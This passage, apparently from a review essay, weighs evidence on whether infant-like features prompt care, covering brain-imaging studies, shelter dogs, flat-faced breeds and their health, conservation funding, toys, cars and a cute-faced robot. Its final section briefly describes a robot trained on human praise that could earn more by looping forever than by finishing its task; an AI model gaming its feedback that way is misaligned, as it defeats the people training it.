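Kawaguchi and Waller relay another explanation, that parenthood makes the difference. Perhaps mothers find every baby rewarding, while women without children respond more to the cute ones. A 2015 review by Luo, Ma and colleagues, *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces*, mistakenly lists Glocker's participants as mothers, which would rule out this explanation if it were correct.

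The study by Bos and colleagues is a better reason to doubt the explanation. Their participants were also childless and about the same age as Glocker's, yet the faces produced no significant activity in the nucleus accumbens. The cuter versions did not produce more reward activity than the less cute ones. The alteration had its clearest effect in the amygdala, which responds to emotionally important or unusual things and was more active for the least cute faces.

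Bos and colleagues point out that a separate group of people had rated the low versions as less typical. The amygdala may therefore have responded to faces that looked slightly wrong. Many brain areas respond both to rewards and to anything that stands out, so activity there is hard to interpret unless researchers vary a face's cuteness separately from its unusualness.

The later fMRI studies may have missed a real effect. They used only nine babies and showed each one six times in a session, so participants may have stopped reacting to small differences. Glocker's team used 17 babies and showed each picture once. But small studies can also produce a positive result by chance. Glocker's study had only 16 participants, and two similar, slightly larger fMRI studies did not find that infant features increase reward activity, so her result alone is not enough to establish the effect.

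### Puppies, babies and a mother's own dog

Neither Kringelbach's nor Glocker's experiment included animals. Glocker and colleagues suggest that their finding helps explain "the urge to care for anything that resembles a baby", and mention the teddy bear and the Volkswagen Beetle, but their participants saw only human babies.

In 2012 Caria and colleagues used fMRI to compare how sixteen adults without children responded to the faces of human and animal infants and adults. According to Luo and colleagues, infant faces produced more activity than adult faces in areas that include the supplementary motor area, which helps people prepare movements. Borgi and Cirulli (2016), in *Pet Face*, a review of why people are attracted to pets, report that human infants produced more activity than animals in the circuits for preparing to communicate.

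The finding suggests that people get ready to interact with a baby in a way they don't with a puppy. *Regional Brain Responses Are Biased Toward Infant Facial Expressions*, an fMRI study of women without children, describes this kind of motor activity as preparation for communicating with infants and for attachment and caregiving. The activity therefore fits both the social view and the caregiving view.

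It also fits the idea that people judge the cuteness of babies and animals in the same way but then react to them differently. A person might find a baby and a puppy equally cute, then prepare to smile and talk to the baby and to stroke the puppy. As Borgi and Cirulli point out, most such studies did not measure the infant features in their pictures, so a stronger response to human babies might come from stronger infant features, from their being human, or from something else in the photographs.

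In a 2014 study by Stoeckel and colleagues, 14 mothers with a child aged between 2 and 10 looked at photographs of their own child and their own dog in an fMRI scanner. Borgi and Cirulli report that both sets of photographs produced activity in brain areas that deal with emotion, reward, attachment, memory and faces. Some other reward areas, which matter in close human relationships, responded only to the child. The dog produced more activity than the child in areas that process faces and social information, perhaps because dogs can't talk and their owners rely more on reading their expressions.

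This is good evidence that attachment to a pet and attachment to a child have something in common, but much weaker evidence about the baby schema. A mother's love for her nine-year-old doesn't depend on round cheeks, and she would presumably respond to her dog even if it had a long, narrow head. Affection built up over years could produce all of the shared activity. To isolate the effect of infant features, the study would have had to show the mothers unfamiliar children and dogs whose features varied.

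The hormonal response to dogs may resemble the response to babies. Borgi and Cirulli describe a study by Nagasawa and colleagues in which owners whose dogs gazed at them more had more oxytocin in their urine. The owners' affection in turn raised the dogs' oxytocin. Gazing between mothers and infants is thought to work in much the same way. Hand-raised wolves and their keepers did not show this pattern, although they also knew each other well.

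That makes familiarity alone an unlikely explanation, but the cue was the dog's behaviour, not the shape of its face. Borgi and Cirulli see pets as more than substitutes for babies. They think that cuteness encourages social engagement in general and that the bond with a pet can meet some of the same needs as a human friendship.

### What reward activity can show about care

Even if babies and puppies produced identical activity in a reward area of the brain, people might not want to look after either. The more often that area is active in people who have no wish to give care, the weaker its activity is as evidence of such a wish.

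In a hypothetical example, a reward area of the brain is active 80 per cent of the time when people want to look after what they see, and 40 per cent of the time when they merely enjoy seeing it. If both cases are equally common, finding the area active raises the probability that a person wants to give care from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. If the area is active 70 per cent of the time during mere enjoyment, the probability rises only to 53 per cent.

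Reward areas respond to many things besides babies. Kringelbach and colleagues cite studies in which activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex varied with people's ratings of smells, tastes and touch. Glocker and colleagues cite others that link the brain region containing the nucleus accumbens to cooperation and charitable giving. They interpret these findings as signs that the region has a wider role in altruism, but the findings also show that many different motives can involve the same area.

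Experiments with smell have the same difficulty. In *The scent of cuteness*, 78 women smelled the body odour of infants or teenagers, or of their own and other people's infants, during fMRI scans. Infants' odour produced more activity in reward areas than teenagers' did, as the researchers had predicted. But teenagers' odour activated those areas too, so activity there is weak evidence of a wish to nurse. Infants' odour also produced more activity in the network for smell, where the researchers had expected no difference.

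The women in Glocker's scanner rated only how cute the babies were, not whether they wanted to look after them. The 33 mothers in the EEG study rated their willingness to look after the babies, and it was clearly lower for the low versions than for the high ones. Yet their recorded brain responses to the two did not differ, so a stated wish to give care can evidently change without any change that this method detects.

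Many researchers think oxytocin promotes parental care, so Bos and colleagues expected it to increase reward activity when women looked at babies. Instead, it reduced activity in two reward areas and in the amygdala. The participants all used hormonal contraceptives, which may have altered the effect. But if oxytocin does promote care, less reward activity doesn't necessarily mean less willingness to provide it.

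The best evidence for a connection comes from questionnaires about nurturing. Among the women without children, those who described themselves as more nurturing had more activity in the putamen, another reward area, when they saw babies after taking the placebo (*r* = 0.60). In mothers, Endendijk and colleagues found correlations of 0.58 and 0.47 for the left and right putamen. With 23 people in each sample, the true correlations could be a good deal lower, but the two results agree.

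The questionnaire measured nurturing partly by whether people agreed with statements such as "Babies melt my heart". That is close to asking whether they enjoy looking at babies, which would explain a link with reward even if the link had nothing to do with care. A separate scale measured how willing people said they were to protect a child, for example by hurting anyone who threatened one. The mothers' scores on that scale were not significantly related to their brain responses.

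## Whether cuteness changes how animals are treated

People's choices are better evidence than brain scans or cuteness ratings, which can't show whether people who like the look of an animal will look after it. Choices are particularly good evidence when people have to give something up. Some experiments ask for imaginary choices, such as which of two puppies a person would adopt. Real adoptions, purchases and donations are harder to interpret, because people have many reasons for picking an animal, but they have real consequences for the animals.

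### Imaginary gifts and adoptions

In *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species* (2015), Golle and colleagues had 24 students rate the cuteness of 300 photographs of white babies, African babies and puppies. They then made pairs in which one face had an average rating of about 5.5 out of 7 and the other about 2.9. Another 180 people, all white, each saw pairs from one of the three groups. They chose which infant they would rather give a toy to, and then which they would rather adopt. The table shows how often a typical participant picked the cuter face, calculated from the published statistical models.

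| Imaginary choice | White babies | African babies | Puppies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a toy | 76% | 70% | 82% |
| Adopt | 77% | 80% | 88% |

Cuteness mattered most for puppies, but Lorenz's features may not be what made some puppies cuter than others. Golle and colleagues applied Glocker's six measurements to the faces and found that the cuter white babies had wider faces and longer foreheads. The cuter puppies did not differ reliably from the less cute ones on any of the six. The difference may have come from fur, ears, colouring or some aspect of shape that the measurements missed.

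The experiment also forced people to choose, so even someone who would never adopt a dog had to pick a puppy, and had no reason to pick the less appealing one. The results therefore show that cuteness can decide between two puppies when little else distinguishes them, but not that it makes anyone want to adopt.

Archer and Monton came a little closer to measuring care by asking 163 people to rate the attractiveness of 18 faces from 1 to 7. Puppies (5.66) and human babies (5.64) scored about the same. Adult cats with infant features averaged 4.64, compared with 3.37 for those without. The difference was smaller for adult dogs, at 5.16 and 4.91. The study used only two photographs of each kind, so one unusually attractive dog could have changed the result.

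The pet owners in the sample also answered 35 questions about their attachment to their own animal, such as how much time they spent stroking it and whether they would keep searching if it got lost. More attached owners gave higher ratings to puppies and kittens (*r* = 0.35) and to adult pets with infant features (*r* = 0.33). The link was weaker for adult pets without those features (*r* = 0.21).

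Archer and Monton suggest that infant features attract people to an animal, which helps a bond form. But affection for a pet could also make similar faces more attractive. Owners rated pets' faces about 0.8 points higher than non-owners did when the faces had infant features, and about 0.9 points higher when they didn't, so owners were not especially sensitive to the features. Attachment to a pet was also almost unrelated to how attractive people found human babies (*r* = 0.05), which counts against the idea that devoted pet owners are simply people with a strong response to babies.

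### Dogs waiting for a home

In *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013) tested whether a more infant-like expression helps shelter dogs find a home. At four British shelters, they filmed each dog for two minutes while an experimenter stood in front of its kennel with one hand held out. They counted how often the dog raised its inner brow, which makes the eyes look larger, and recorded how many days it waited for a home. All 27 dogs in the analysis were bull breeds, which limited the influence of breed.

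Dogs that raised their brows more often left the shelter sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.50. Waller and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the expected wait in days as 114.12 × *n*^−0.515, where *n* is the number of brow raises. It predicts a wait of about 50 days for five brow raises, 35 for ten and 28 for fifteen. Dogs that wagged their tails for longer waited longer, although people usually take wagging as a sign of friendliness.

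These results are fragile. The researchers tested twelve characteristics and acknowledge that none of the correlations would be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. They also excluded two dogs that had waited 82 and 87 days.

Even if the link is real, adopters may have been responding to something other than large eyes. People raise their inner brows when they are sad, so a dog that does the same may look unhappy. Waller and colleagues mention this possibility, and suggest that the expression may look sad because it makes a face seem younger and more vulnerable. Pitying an unhappy dog is arguably closer to caring about it than liking its big eyes is.

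The dogs may also have been showing interest in people. According to *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (2021), the brow movement is associated with where a dog is looking. A dog that keeps looking up at visitors would then raise its brow often, and visitors might like the attention. This explanation fits Waller's data, in which dogs that spent more time at the front of the kennel also tended to leave the shelter sooner.

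Waller and colleagues took their result as a sign that human preferences may have helped shape dogs during domestication. *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019) supports this with evidence that dogs make the movement more often and more strongly than wolves. But *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too* (2024) reports that coyotes, which people never domesticated, can also make it, so the expression may be older than any human preference for it.

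Older dogs also stayed longer at two New York shelters, according to 1,264 adoption records described in the review *Acquiring a Pet Dog*. The review adds that nobody knows whether puppies' looks explain the difference. Adopters may think a puppy has had no time to learn bad habits, or may want to raise a dog from the start.

Puppies' looks change quickly with age. In a 2018 study by Chersini, Wynne and colleagues, 51 students rated photographs of three breeds at ages from birth to seven months. Newborns got the lowest ratings, according to ASU Now's *ASU prof pinpoints optimal age of puppy cuteness* (2018). Attractiveness peaked at 6.3 weeks in cane corsos, 7.7 weeks in Jack Russell terriers and 8.3 weeks in white shepherds.

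Mothers wean their puppies and leave them to fend for themselves at roughly that age. Scientific American's *When Do Puppies Hit “Peak Cuteness” to Humans?* cites estimates that more than 80 per cent of puppies without human care die in their first year. The researchers therefore suggest that looking appealing at this age gives free-living puppies a better chance of being adopted.

On that account, people would find puppies cutest when human help matters most. But the students saw still photographs of pedigree dogs, and none of them adopted one. The match could also be a coincidence, since puppies lose their newborn looks and begin to resemble adults at some point, regardless of when their mothers wean them. Wolves would make a useful comparison because wolf parents look after their young for up to two years. If wolf pups also look most attractive at about eight weeks, the age at which dogs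 wean their puppies can't explain the peak.

### Breeding for a flat face

Shelter visitors choose among dogs that already exist, but people who buy from breeders also influence which dogs are born, so their preferences can change the animals' bodies. The best-known examples are flat-faced breeds such as the Pug, Bulldog and French Bulldog, which vets call *brachycephalic*, meaning short-headed.

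Many writers have credited the baby schema for the popularity of flat-faced dog breeds, but until recently nobody had checked whether these dogs have its features. Paul, Packer and colleagues (2023), in *That brachycephalic look*, measured photographs of 20 adult dogs from each of 42 breeds. Breeds with shorter muzzles had larger foreheads and larger eyes relative to the face, though the result for eyes held for only one of the two measures of muzzle length. Their noses were not smaller. A Pug therefore keeps some infant-like features all its life.

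The same shape can make it hard for a dog to breathe. Breeding has shortened the bones of the face more than the soft tissue inside it. *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this obstructs the airway. Narrow nostrils and misplaced bony structures in the nose restrict the flow of air, and a thick soft palate (the flap at the back of the roof of the mouth) partly blocks the throat. The dog has to suck harder to breathe in. This lowers the pressure in the airway and pulls the surrounding tissue inwards, which narrows the airway further. In some dogs the voice box eventually collapses.

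This condition is called *brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome*, or BOAS. Mild cases involve only noisy breathing, but severe ones can disturb sleep, prevent exercise and cause collapse. Dogs cool themselves mainly by panting, so a dog with a blocked airway also copes badly with heat.

A short skull has shallow eye sockets, so the eyes bulge and the lids may not close over them completely. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, then dries out and is easily scratched, which can lead to painful ulcers. The shallow sockets that expose the eyes to injury also help make them look large and appealing.

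Tomlinson and colleagues listened to the breathing of 898 dogs from 14 breeds before and after three minutes of running. Only 10.9 per cent of Pekingese and 17.4 per cent of Japanese Chins breathed without abnormal noise or difficulty. Earlier tests of the three most popular flat-faced breeds found no signs of breathing trouble in 7 per cent of Pugs, 10 per cent of French Bulldogs and 10.9 per cent of Bulldogs. The Pekingese, which had the worst result of the 14 breeds, is the breed Lorenz drew in 1943 as his example of a lovable dog.

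Not every dog with a sign of BOAS is ill, because the mildest grade covers noises that a vet can hear only through a stethoscope. Muzzle length, nostril width and being overweight together accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in whether dogs had the condition. King Charles Spaniels had less BOAS than their extremely flat faces would predict.

Breeders might therefore be able to keep some of the appealing look and remove much of the disease. Paul and colleagues warn that this depends on the genetics. Breeders could lengthen the muzzle and leave the rest alone if separate genes control the forehead, eyes and muzzle. But if a single change in how the skull grows produces all three, a healthier dog would also look less like a baby.

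### How much shorter their lives are

Flat-faced dogs are so common that these problems affect a large share of pet dogs. In *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (2026), McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues review British veterinary records, in which 17.6 per cent of dogs in 2019 belonged to a flat-faced breed. The French Bulldog was the most common breed among dogs under a year old. Vets diagnosed 24 per cent more disorders a year in flat-faced dogs than in crossbreeds, after adjustment for weight, sex, neutering and insurance. Flat-faced dogs had higher odds of eight of the 30 most common disorders and lower odds of two, and did not differ clearly on the other 20.

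Published figures for lifespan vary enormously, as the table shows.

| Where the figure appears | Measure | Flat-faced dogs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* | Median lifespan | 8.6 years | 12.7 years for other dogs |
| *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* | Life expectancy at birth | 4.5 years for French Bulldogs | 12.7 years for Jack Russell terriers |
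| *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) | Median survival | 11.2 years | 12.8 years for purebreds with medium-length faces |

The very low figure for French Bulldogs is probably misleading. If a breed had existed for only five years, every recorded death would be at age five or younger, however long the dogs could live. A sudden rise in popularity has a similar effect, because most of the dogs are still young and any of these that have died did so early. French Bulldogs at English veterinary practices between 2009 and 2014 had a median age of 1.2 years, according to *Epidemiological associations between brachycephaly and upper respiratory tract disorders in dogs*.

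McMillan and colleagues used records of 584,734 British dogs, 300,000 of which were still alive, and a method that takes living dogs into account, so their estimates are more trustworthy. They estimated median survival at 9.8 years for French Bulldogs and Bulldogs, 11.6 for Pugs and 12.0 for crossbreeds. A loss of about two years is serious in an animal that lives for twelve, but it is much less than the gap of seven or eight years in the life tables.

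### Why people buy them anyway

Most owners seem to know about the health problems. In *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* (2025), a survey of 320 Italian owners, 77.5 per cent said they had heard of the breathing disorder before they got their dog. When asked what had influenced their choice, 94.1 per cent mentioned behaviour and 74.4 per cent mentioned looks. The traits they said they loved included cuteness (92.8 per cent), a human-like face (88.8 per cent) and an appearance that made them feel protective (64.7 per cent).

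The last figure is the most relevant to Lorenz's theory, and it suggests that many owners feel something closer to care than to liking. But the owners were describing dogs they already lived with, and people who love their dog tend to praise everything about it. Eighty-one per cent rated their dog's health as good or excellent. Some may have had healthy dogs, and others may have thought snorting and snoring were normal for the breed.

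For *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?*, Frehner and Hartnack (2026) interviewed 16 owners of these flat-faced dogs in Switzerland and southern Germany. Several described their dog as a child or a substitute for one, and one said that people always reacted well to her dog because "she just has that baby schema". Owners often knew about the breed's problems but stressed how fit their own dog was. Frehner and Hartnack, who criticize such breeding, conclude that information alone won't end it and that laws are needed too.

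These owners do look after their dogs, and *Selection for Short-Nose and Small Size Creates a Behavioural Trade-Off in Dogs* (2025) cites evidence that owners of short-nosed dogs form stronger bonds with them than other owners do. But buying a French Bulldog puppy pays the breeder to produce more puppies with the same face. The purchase doesn't damage that puppy's airway, which has already formed, but a sincere wish to protect one dog can help create others that will struggle to breathe.

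Cuteness can't fully explain the breeds' popularity, however. French Bulldogs became popular within a decade or so, too quickly for a change in their faces or in people's response to infant features to be the cause. A constant preference for those features might explain why flat-faced dogs were likely to become popular, but the timing needs another explanation, such as fashion. The 2025 study of short-nosed dogs lists fashion, imitation, self-expression and status as possible causes alongside the baby schema. The Pekingese has much the same features as the Pug but is far less popular today, which also suggests that fashion plays a part.

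Experience with the breed matters as well. The same study reports that 93 per cent of owners of these breeds would choose the same breed again. Perhaps the face attracts buyers and the dog's character keeps them loyal, as the title of an earlier paper suggests, *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?* (2020). Flat faces may also have spread for reasons unrelated to looks. Paul and colleagues note that Bulldogs and some similar breeds probably began as fighting dogs, for which a short muzzle may have been an advantage.

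*Beauty versus the beast* (2025) found that the British public prefers less extreme body shapes in flat-faced dog breeds. If extreme faces worked as supernormal stimuli, as Tinbergen's striped rod did for gull chicks, people would have preferred the more extreme dogs. Demand for them may instead come from a minority with unusual tastes. The paper also cites research in which owners of flat-faced dogs said appearance influenced their choice of breed more than health or life expectancy.

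### Which wild animals get the money

Conservation funding also favours some animals over others that are in greater danger. Guenard, Hughes and colleagues analysed about 14,600 projects spanning 25 years in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (2025). Funding for the projects totalled only US$1.93 billion, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025).

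*The bias in saving nature* (2025) reports that vertebrates received 83 per cent of conservation funding. Nearly all of that went to mammals and birds, while amphibians, the most threatened group of vertebrates, got 2.5 per cent of recent funding. About 94 per cent of threatened species received nothing, yet nearly a third of the money went to species that aren't threatened.

Funding is also uneven within groups. Focusing on Wildlife's *Most Conservation Funding Goes to Large, ‘Charismatic’ Vertebrates* reports that seven marine turtle species received 87 per cent of the funding for reptiles, although more than a thousand reptile species are threatened. If a thousand other species shared the remaining 13 per cent equally, each turtle species would get, on average, about 950 times as much as each of them.

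Benoit Guénard, who led the study, blames a reliance on the "charisma" of species. But charisma covers much more than cuteness. An adult sea turtle has a beak and wrinkled skin, and few people would say it appeals to them because it looks like a baby. Many frogs have wide heads and very large eyes, yet amphibians get almost no support. Chameleons also have prominent eyes, and the University of Hong Kong lists them among the threatened groups that receive little or no support.

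Borgi and Cirulli identify three characteristics that most consistently make people like an animal: likeness to humans, large size and juvenile features. Likeness to humans probably best explains the broadest differences in how people respond to animals. People feel more positive about species that are closely related to humans or behave like them, and care more about conserving those species. In Borgi and Cirulli's research, even kindergarten children preferred mammals and birds to invertebrates. Cuteness may matter more within a group, where it could help a panda attract more funding than a less appealing bear, but we can't tell from the funding totals because nobody scored the species for infant features.

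Fame may also explain why some animals get more help than others. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes a study by Bellon of US agencies' spending on threatened species. A species' popularity on the internet affected its funding more than the government's own priority ranking did. Cuteness may still play a part, since a cute animal may become famous because people share pictures of it. Funding can also make an animal famous, through the campaigns and documentaries that come with it.

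Some of the imbalance may have causes other than people's preferences. Large animals need more land and cost more to protect, and money spent on their habitat can help smaller species that live there. Scientists also know too little about many invertebrates to design conservation projects for them. Records of conservation work are incomplete too. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* (2024) found that conservation action was clearly insufficient or absent for 58 per cent of threatened land species, but couldn't determine how many were neglected and how many had received help that the main databases had missed.

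Most of the money in these studies came from governments and organisations, whose staff follow policies and write reports, so their decisions are weak evidence of what an individual feels on seeing an animal. An experiment with real donations could measure the effect of cuteness much better. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar threatened mammal to every donor in the same words and vary only the proportions of its face in the photograph. Size, fame and likeness to humans would stay almost constant, so any difference in donations would come from the face.

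## Cartoons, toys, cars and robots

Researchers can change the facial proportions of a drawing, toy or machine more easily than those of a living animal. Objects are also a harder test of the idea that infant features prompt care because, unlike a stray kitten, they have no needs.

Studies of objects can help show how few infant-like features are enough to draw a response, and whether that response is care or only enjoyment. The answers depend heavily on what a study measured, because a person can like a toy, buy it or forgive its faults without wanting to protect it.

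### How far a drawing can exaggerate

Line drawings suited the early experiments because an artist can alter one feature without changing the others. For *Experimentelle Untersuchungen zum "Kindchenschema"* (1965), Hückstedt varied the curve of the forehead and the size of the upper head in profile drawings. People tended to prefer heads that were more domed than a real baby's, which is what we would expect if exaggerated infant features act as a supernormal stimulus.

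In Sternglanz, Gray and Murakami's *Adult preferences for infantile facial features* (1977), students rated the attractiveness of drawn babies whose features varied systematically. Geldart, Maurer and Henderson (1999), in *Effects of the height of the internal features of faces*, report that the students preferred faces with the eyes, nose and mouth at a medium height. They least liked faces with high features, which leave a small forehead and a large chin. Lowering the features, which enlarges the forehead, therefore added appeal only up to a point.

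*Adult Responses to Infant Cuteness* (Hildebrandt, 1976) describes an earlier version of the same work. Students rated one variation of each feature above the others. Men gave higher ratings than women but preferred the same variations, and experience with children made no difference.

Hückstedt and Sternglanz could both be right. Appeal may keep rising a little beyond the proportions of a real baby and then fall, and the peak may come at a greater degree of exaggeration for skull shape than for eye position. Later writers often mention only the rise. Cunningham (1986) cites Sternglanz's study, among others, for the claim that people respond more positively even to "supernormal" infant features than to the features of older people. That is compatible with a peak, because an exaggerated baby can be more appealing than an adult but less appealing than an ordinary baby. *Are Brachycephalic Dogs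 Really Cute?* mentions evidence that people prefer children's faces with exaggerated infant features, but such exaggeration can be modest. Glocker's high versions, for example, stayed within the normal range.

Geldart and colleagues tested how the height of the features affects the attractiveness of adult faces, using drawings with one group of 72 students and colour photographs with another. In the low version, which had the most babyish placement, the forehead was 2.4 times as long as the chin. The ratio was 1.4 in the medium version and 0.87 in the high version. Both groups found the high version least attractive. Students found the medium version more attractive than the low one in the drawings, but not reliably in the photographs. The low version was not the clear favourite in either group, although people can find a face cute without finding it attractive.

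Five-month-old babies who saw the same pictures looked slightly longer at drawings with high features than at those with low ones. Like the young babies who looked longer at adults of their own race, they showed no attraction to infant proportions. Geldart and colleagues infer that experience after early infancy may shape the adult preference.

If a face's appeal peaks at some level of exaggeration, an experiment that compares only two versions of it can easily mislead. Suppose eyes look cutest when they are 15 per cent larger than normal. A researcher who enlarges them by 10 per cent will conclude that larger eyes are cuter, while one who enlarges them by 40 per cent may conclude the opposite. Many experiments on products and robots have compared only two versions.

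A few infant-like features in a drawing are enough to affect cuteness ratings. Paul and colleagues cite early experiments in which more youthful proportions made drawings of children and animals, and even cartoons of inanimate objects, look cuter. Hildebrandt describes a 1970 study by Hess in which people's pupils widened more for stylised faces with more infant features. But pupils also react to brightness and mental effort, so this is weak evidence of tenderness. Hildebrandt adds that studies of line drawings don't settle whether people respond to real babies in the same way.

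### Mickey Mouse grows younger

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould applied Lorenz's idea to Mickey Mouse in a 1979 essay, later reprinted as *A Biological Homage to Mickey Mouse*. He measured official drawings of Mickey from the early 1930s, 1947 and the 1970s. Over that time, Mickey's eyes grew from 27 to 42 per cent of the length of his head, and his head from 42.7 to 48.1 per cent of the length of his body.

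The third measurement was an indicator of skull size. Disney's artists had moved Mickey's front ear backwards, which gave him a rounded forehead instead of a sloping one. The distance from his nose to his front ear rose from 71.7 to 95.6 per cent of the distance to his rear ear. On all three measures, Mickey had moved towards the proportions of his young nephew Morty.

Mickey also became much better behaved as he turned into a national symbol. In his early films he played tunes on other animals by squeezing them and pulling their tails. Gould thought the younger face suited the milder character. He also measured Mortimer, a disreputable rival from a 1936 cartoon. Mortimer's head was 29 per cent of his body length, compared with 45 per cent for Mickey, and his snout took up 80 per cent of his head, compared with 49 per cent for Mickey.

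This is a neat illustration, but it involves one character and a handful of drawings, and Gould didn't measure how audiences reacted. Mickey was already world-famous in the early 1930s, when he had his smallest eyes and lowest forehead, so he can't have needed infant features to become popular. The comparison with Mortimer suggests that artists use such features to show which characters are harmless. Viewers may read these features the same way and like Mickey more for them, without feeling that he needs care.

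### Who chose the teddy bear's face

Teddy bears changed in a similar way. Hinde and Barden measured bears in a museum exhibition for *The evolution of the teddy bear* (1985). The earliest, from the early 1900s, had low foreheads and long snouts, much like real bears. Later ones had higher foreheads and shorter snouts. Hinde and Barden compared this to natural selection, with customers as the environment. If babyish bears sell better, manufacturers will make more of them, even without knowing about the baby schema.

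In *The survival of the cutest* (1995), Morris, Reddy and Bunting offered children aged four, six and eight a choice between teddy bears with infant-like features and teddy bears with more adult ones. The six- and eight-year-olds preferred the infant-like bears, but the four-year-olds did not.

Small children are the main owners of teddy bears, but adults usually pay for them. If four-year-olds don't care about the bear's proportions, the preferences that shaped it probably belonged to parents, grandparents and perhaps older children. Adults buy bears with faces they find appealing, so manufacturers make more like them. Breeders of flat-faced dogs respond to buyers in much the same way.

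However, the evidence about young children is mixed. In a 2013 study, Borgi and Cirulli found that children aged two to six showed some preference for infant-like features in teddy bears. But the choice between two unfamiliar bears may have little to do with what makes a child love one, since a child who has slept with the same bear for a year would probably not swap it for a more infant-like one.

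Sales figures would be a better test of the selection explanation, but Hinde and Barden had only the bears. Fashion, cheaper materials or a few influential designs could also have shortened the snout. Even if infant features sold more bears, buyers might have felt tenderness for the child who would receive the bear rather than for the bear.

### Headlights as eyes

In *Isn't It Cute*, Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) tested whether the effect extends to cars, which, unlike teddy bears, don't represent animals. They cite eye-tracking research in which people comparing cars with faces matched the headlights to eyes, the grille to a nose, and the air intake or grille to a mouth.

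A graphic designer altered photographs of 16 car fronts without their logos, making the headlights 20 per cent larger and the middle grille 20 per cent smaller. The designer also made the air intake 20 per cent narrower and 20 per cent taller, because babies have small mouths with relatively thick lips. For comparison, the designer made similar changes to 16 young adults' faces, but only by 10 per cent, because changes of 20 per cent had looked unnatural.

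Fifty-seven students took part, each seeing only cars or only faces. Usable data on cuteness came from 28 students in the car group and 21 in the face group. Sensors on the skin recorded activity in the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth and the muscle that draws the brows together in a frown. Such sensors can detect activity too slight to see. To hide the purpose, the researchers told students that the sensors measured skin conductance.

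The students rated every picture for attractiveness and then, after a break, for cuteness. They saw each picture twice in each round. The table shows the results for cars. Muscle activity is given as the change from just before each picture appeared, in standard deviations of each person's own readings.

| Measure | Original cars | Altered cars |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 3.61 |
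| Cuteness (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 3.75 |
| Smile muscle, first showing in the cuteness round | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| Smile muscle, second showing in the cuteness round | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Students rated the altered cars as cuter (*p* = 0.001), but the average rating was still below the midpoint of the scale. They agreed less about cars than about faces. The average difference in cuteness was 0.73 times the standard deviation of that difference for cars and 1.58 times for faces, calculated from the published *t* values.

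The smile muscle was more active for the altered cars at the first showing (*p* = 0.008), and the difference appeared within a second. Frown muscle activity did not differ between the two versions. At the second showing, the difference in smile muscle activity disappeared, mainly because the response to the original cars had risen. Miesler and colleagues suggest that babyish features may help only when people see a design for the first time.

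But the order of the two rounds makes that unlikely. Students had already seen every car twice while rating its attractiveness, and the altered cars had produced no extra smiling then. The effect appeared when they saw each car for the third time and were asked about its cuteness, so the question seems to have mattered more than novelty.

Miesler and colleagues acknowledge that asking for cuteness ratings made students think about cuteness, so they can't say whether the smiles would have occurred otherwise. When they excluded students who had some idea of the study's purpose, the pattern stayed the same but some results lost significance. In Hildebrandt's experiment with photographs of real babies, 40 students looked longer at the babies they ranked as cuter, but activity in the same cheek muscle did not differ reliably with cuteness.

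The experiment shows that enlarged headlights and a smaller grille can make a car look slightly cuter to people who are thinking about cuteness. The participants didn't find the altered cars more attractive, and nobody asked them which car they would buy or whether they felt protective towards the cars.

### Cute goods and spending

A cute design could still sell a product if customers noticed the cuteness at the right moment. Miesler and colleagues advise marketers to create a setting where cuteness is relevant, for example by presenting the product as something that needs care. The makers of Cabbage Patch Kids, soft round-faced dolls that sold in enormous numbers in the 1980s, had already done this by including adoption papers with each doll, so the buyer could think of the purchase as taking in a child. Miesler and colleagues expect trucks and powerful sports cars to gain nothing from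 looking cute, because people who buy them want strength.

Consumer research suggests that some kinds of cuteness work differently. In "So Cute I Could Eat It Up" (2014), Nenkov and Scott distinguished baby-like cuteness from whimsical cuteness, which is found in playful objects that need not resemble a baby. In one experiment, people who used a whimsical scoop served themselves more ice cream than those who used a plain one. Across four studies, whimsical products made people more likely to indulge themselves, while baby-like cuteness did not.

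Nenkov and Scott propose that whimsical products make people think of fun and rewarding themselves, while baby-like ones make them think of vulnerability and caretaking. This gives Lorenz's view some support, because it suggests that infant features prompt something more specific than a good mood. It also means that consuming more after seeing something "cute" is poor evidence that people are responding to infant features.

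These experiments measured how cute products affect other choices, such as how much ice cream to take. They don't show that people will pay more for a baby-faced kettle than for a plain one. To find out, a shop could sell the same kettle at the same price with two or three different faces and count the sales.

### Praise for a clumsy robot

Unlike cars and kettles, robots act, so people can judge what they do. Some robots learn from those judgements. In a method called TAMER, a person watches the robot and presses a key to praise or criticise it. The robot builds a model of what the person approves of and chooses the actions the model predicts will earn the most approval.

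Training a robot on human praise works badly if people are too generous. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite an earlier experiment in which 17 per cent of participants kept praising a program that played Tetris terribly. Too much praise can also trap a robot in a loop. If four moves bring it back to where it started and earn three points of praise and one of criticism, each lap gains two points. A robot that adds up expected future praise will then do better by circling forever than by finishing the job.

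Eggers and colleagues tested whether a cute face makes people more generous. They attached a tablet to a robot with a mechanical arm and displayed one of two simple faces on it. The cute face had large eyes halfway down, which left a high forehead, and the other had smaller eyes placed higher. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. For each face, they saw two attempts that succeeded, or nearly did, and two that clearly failed.

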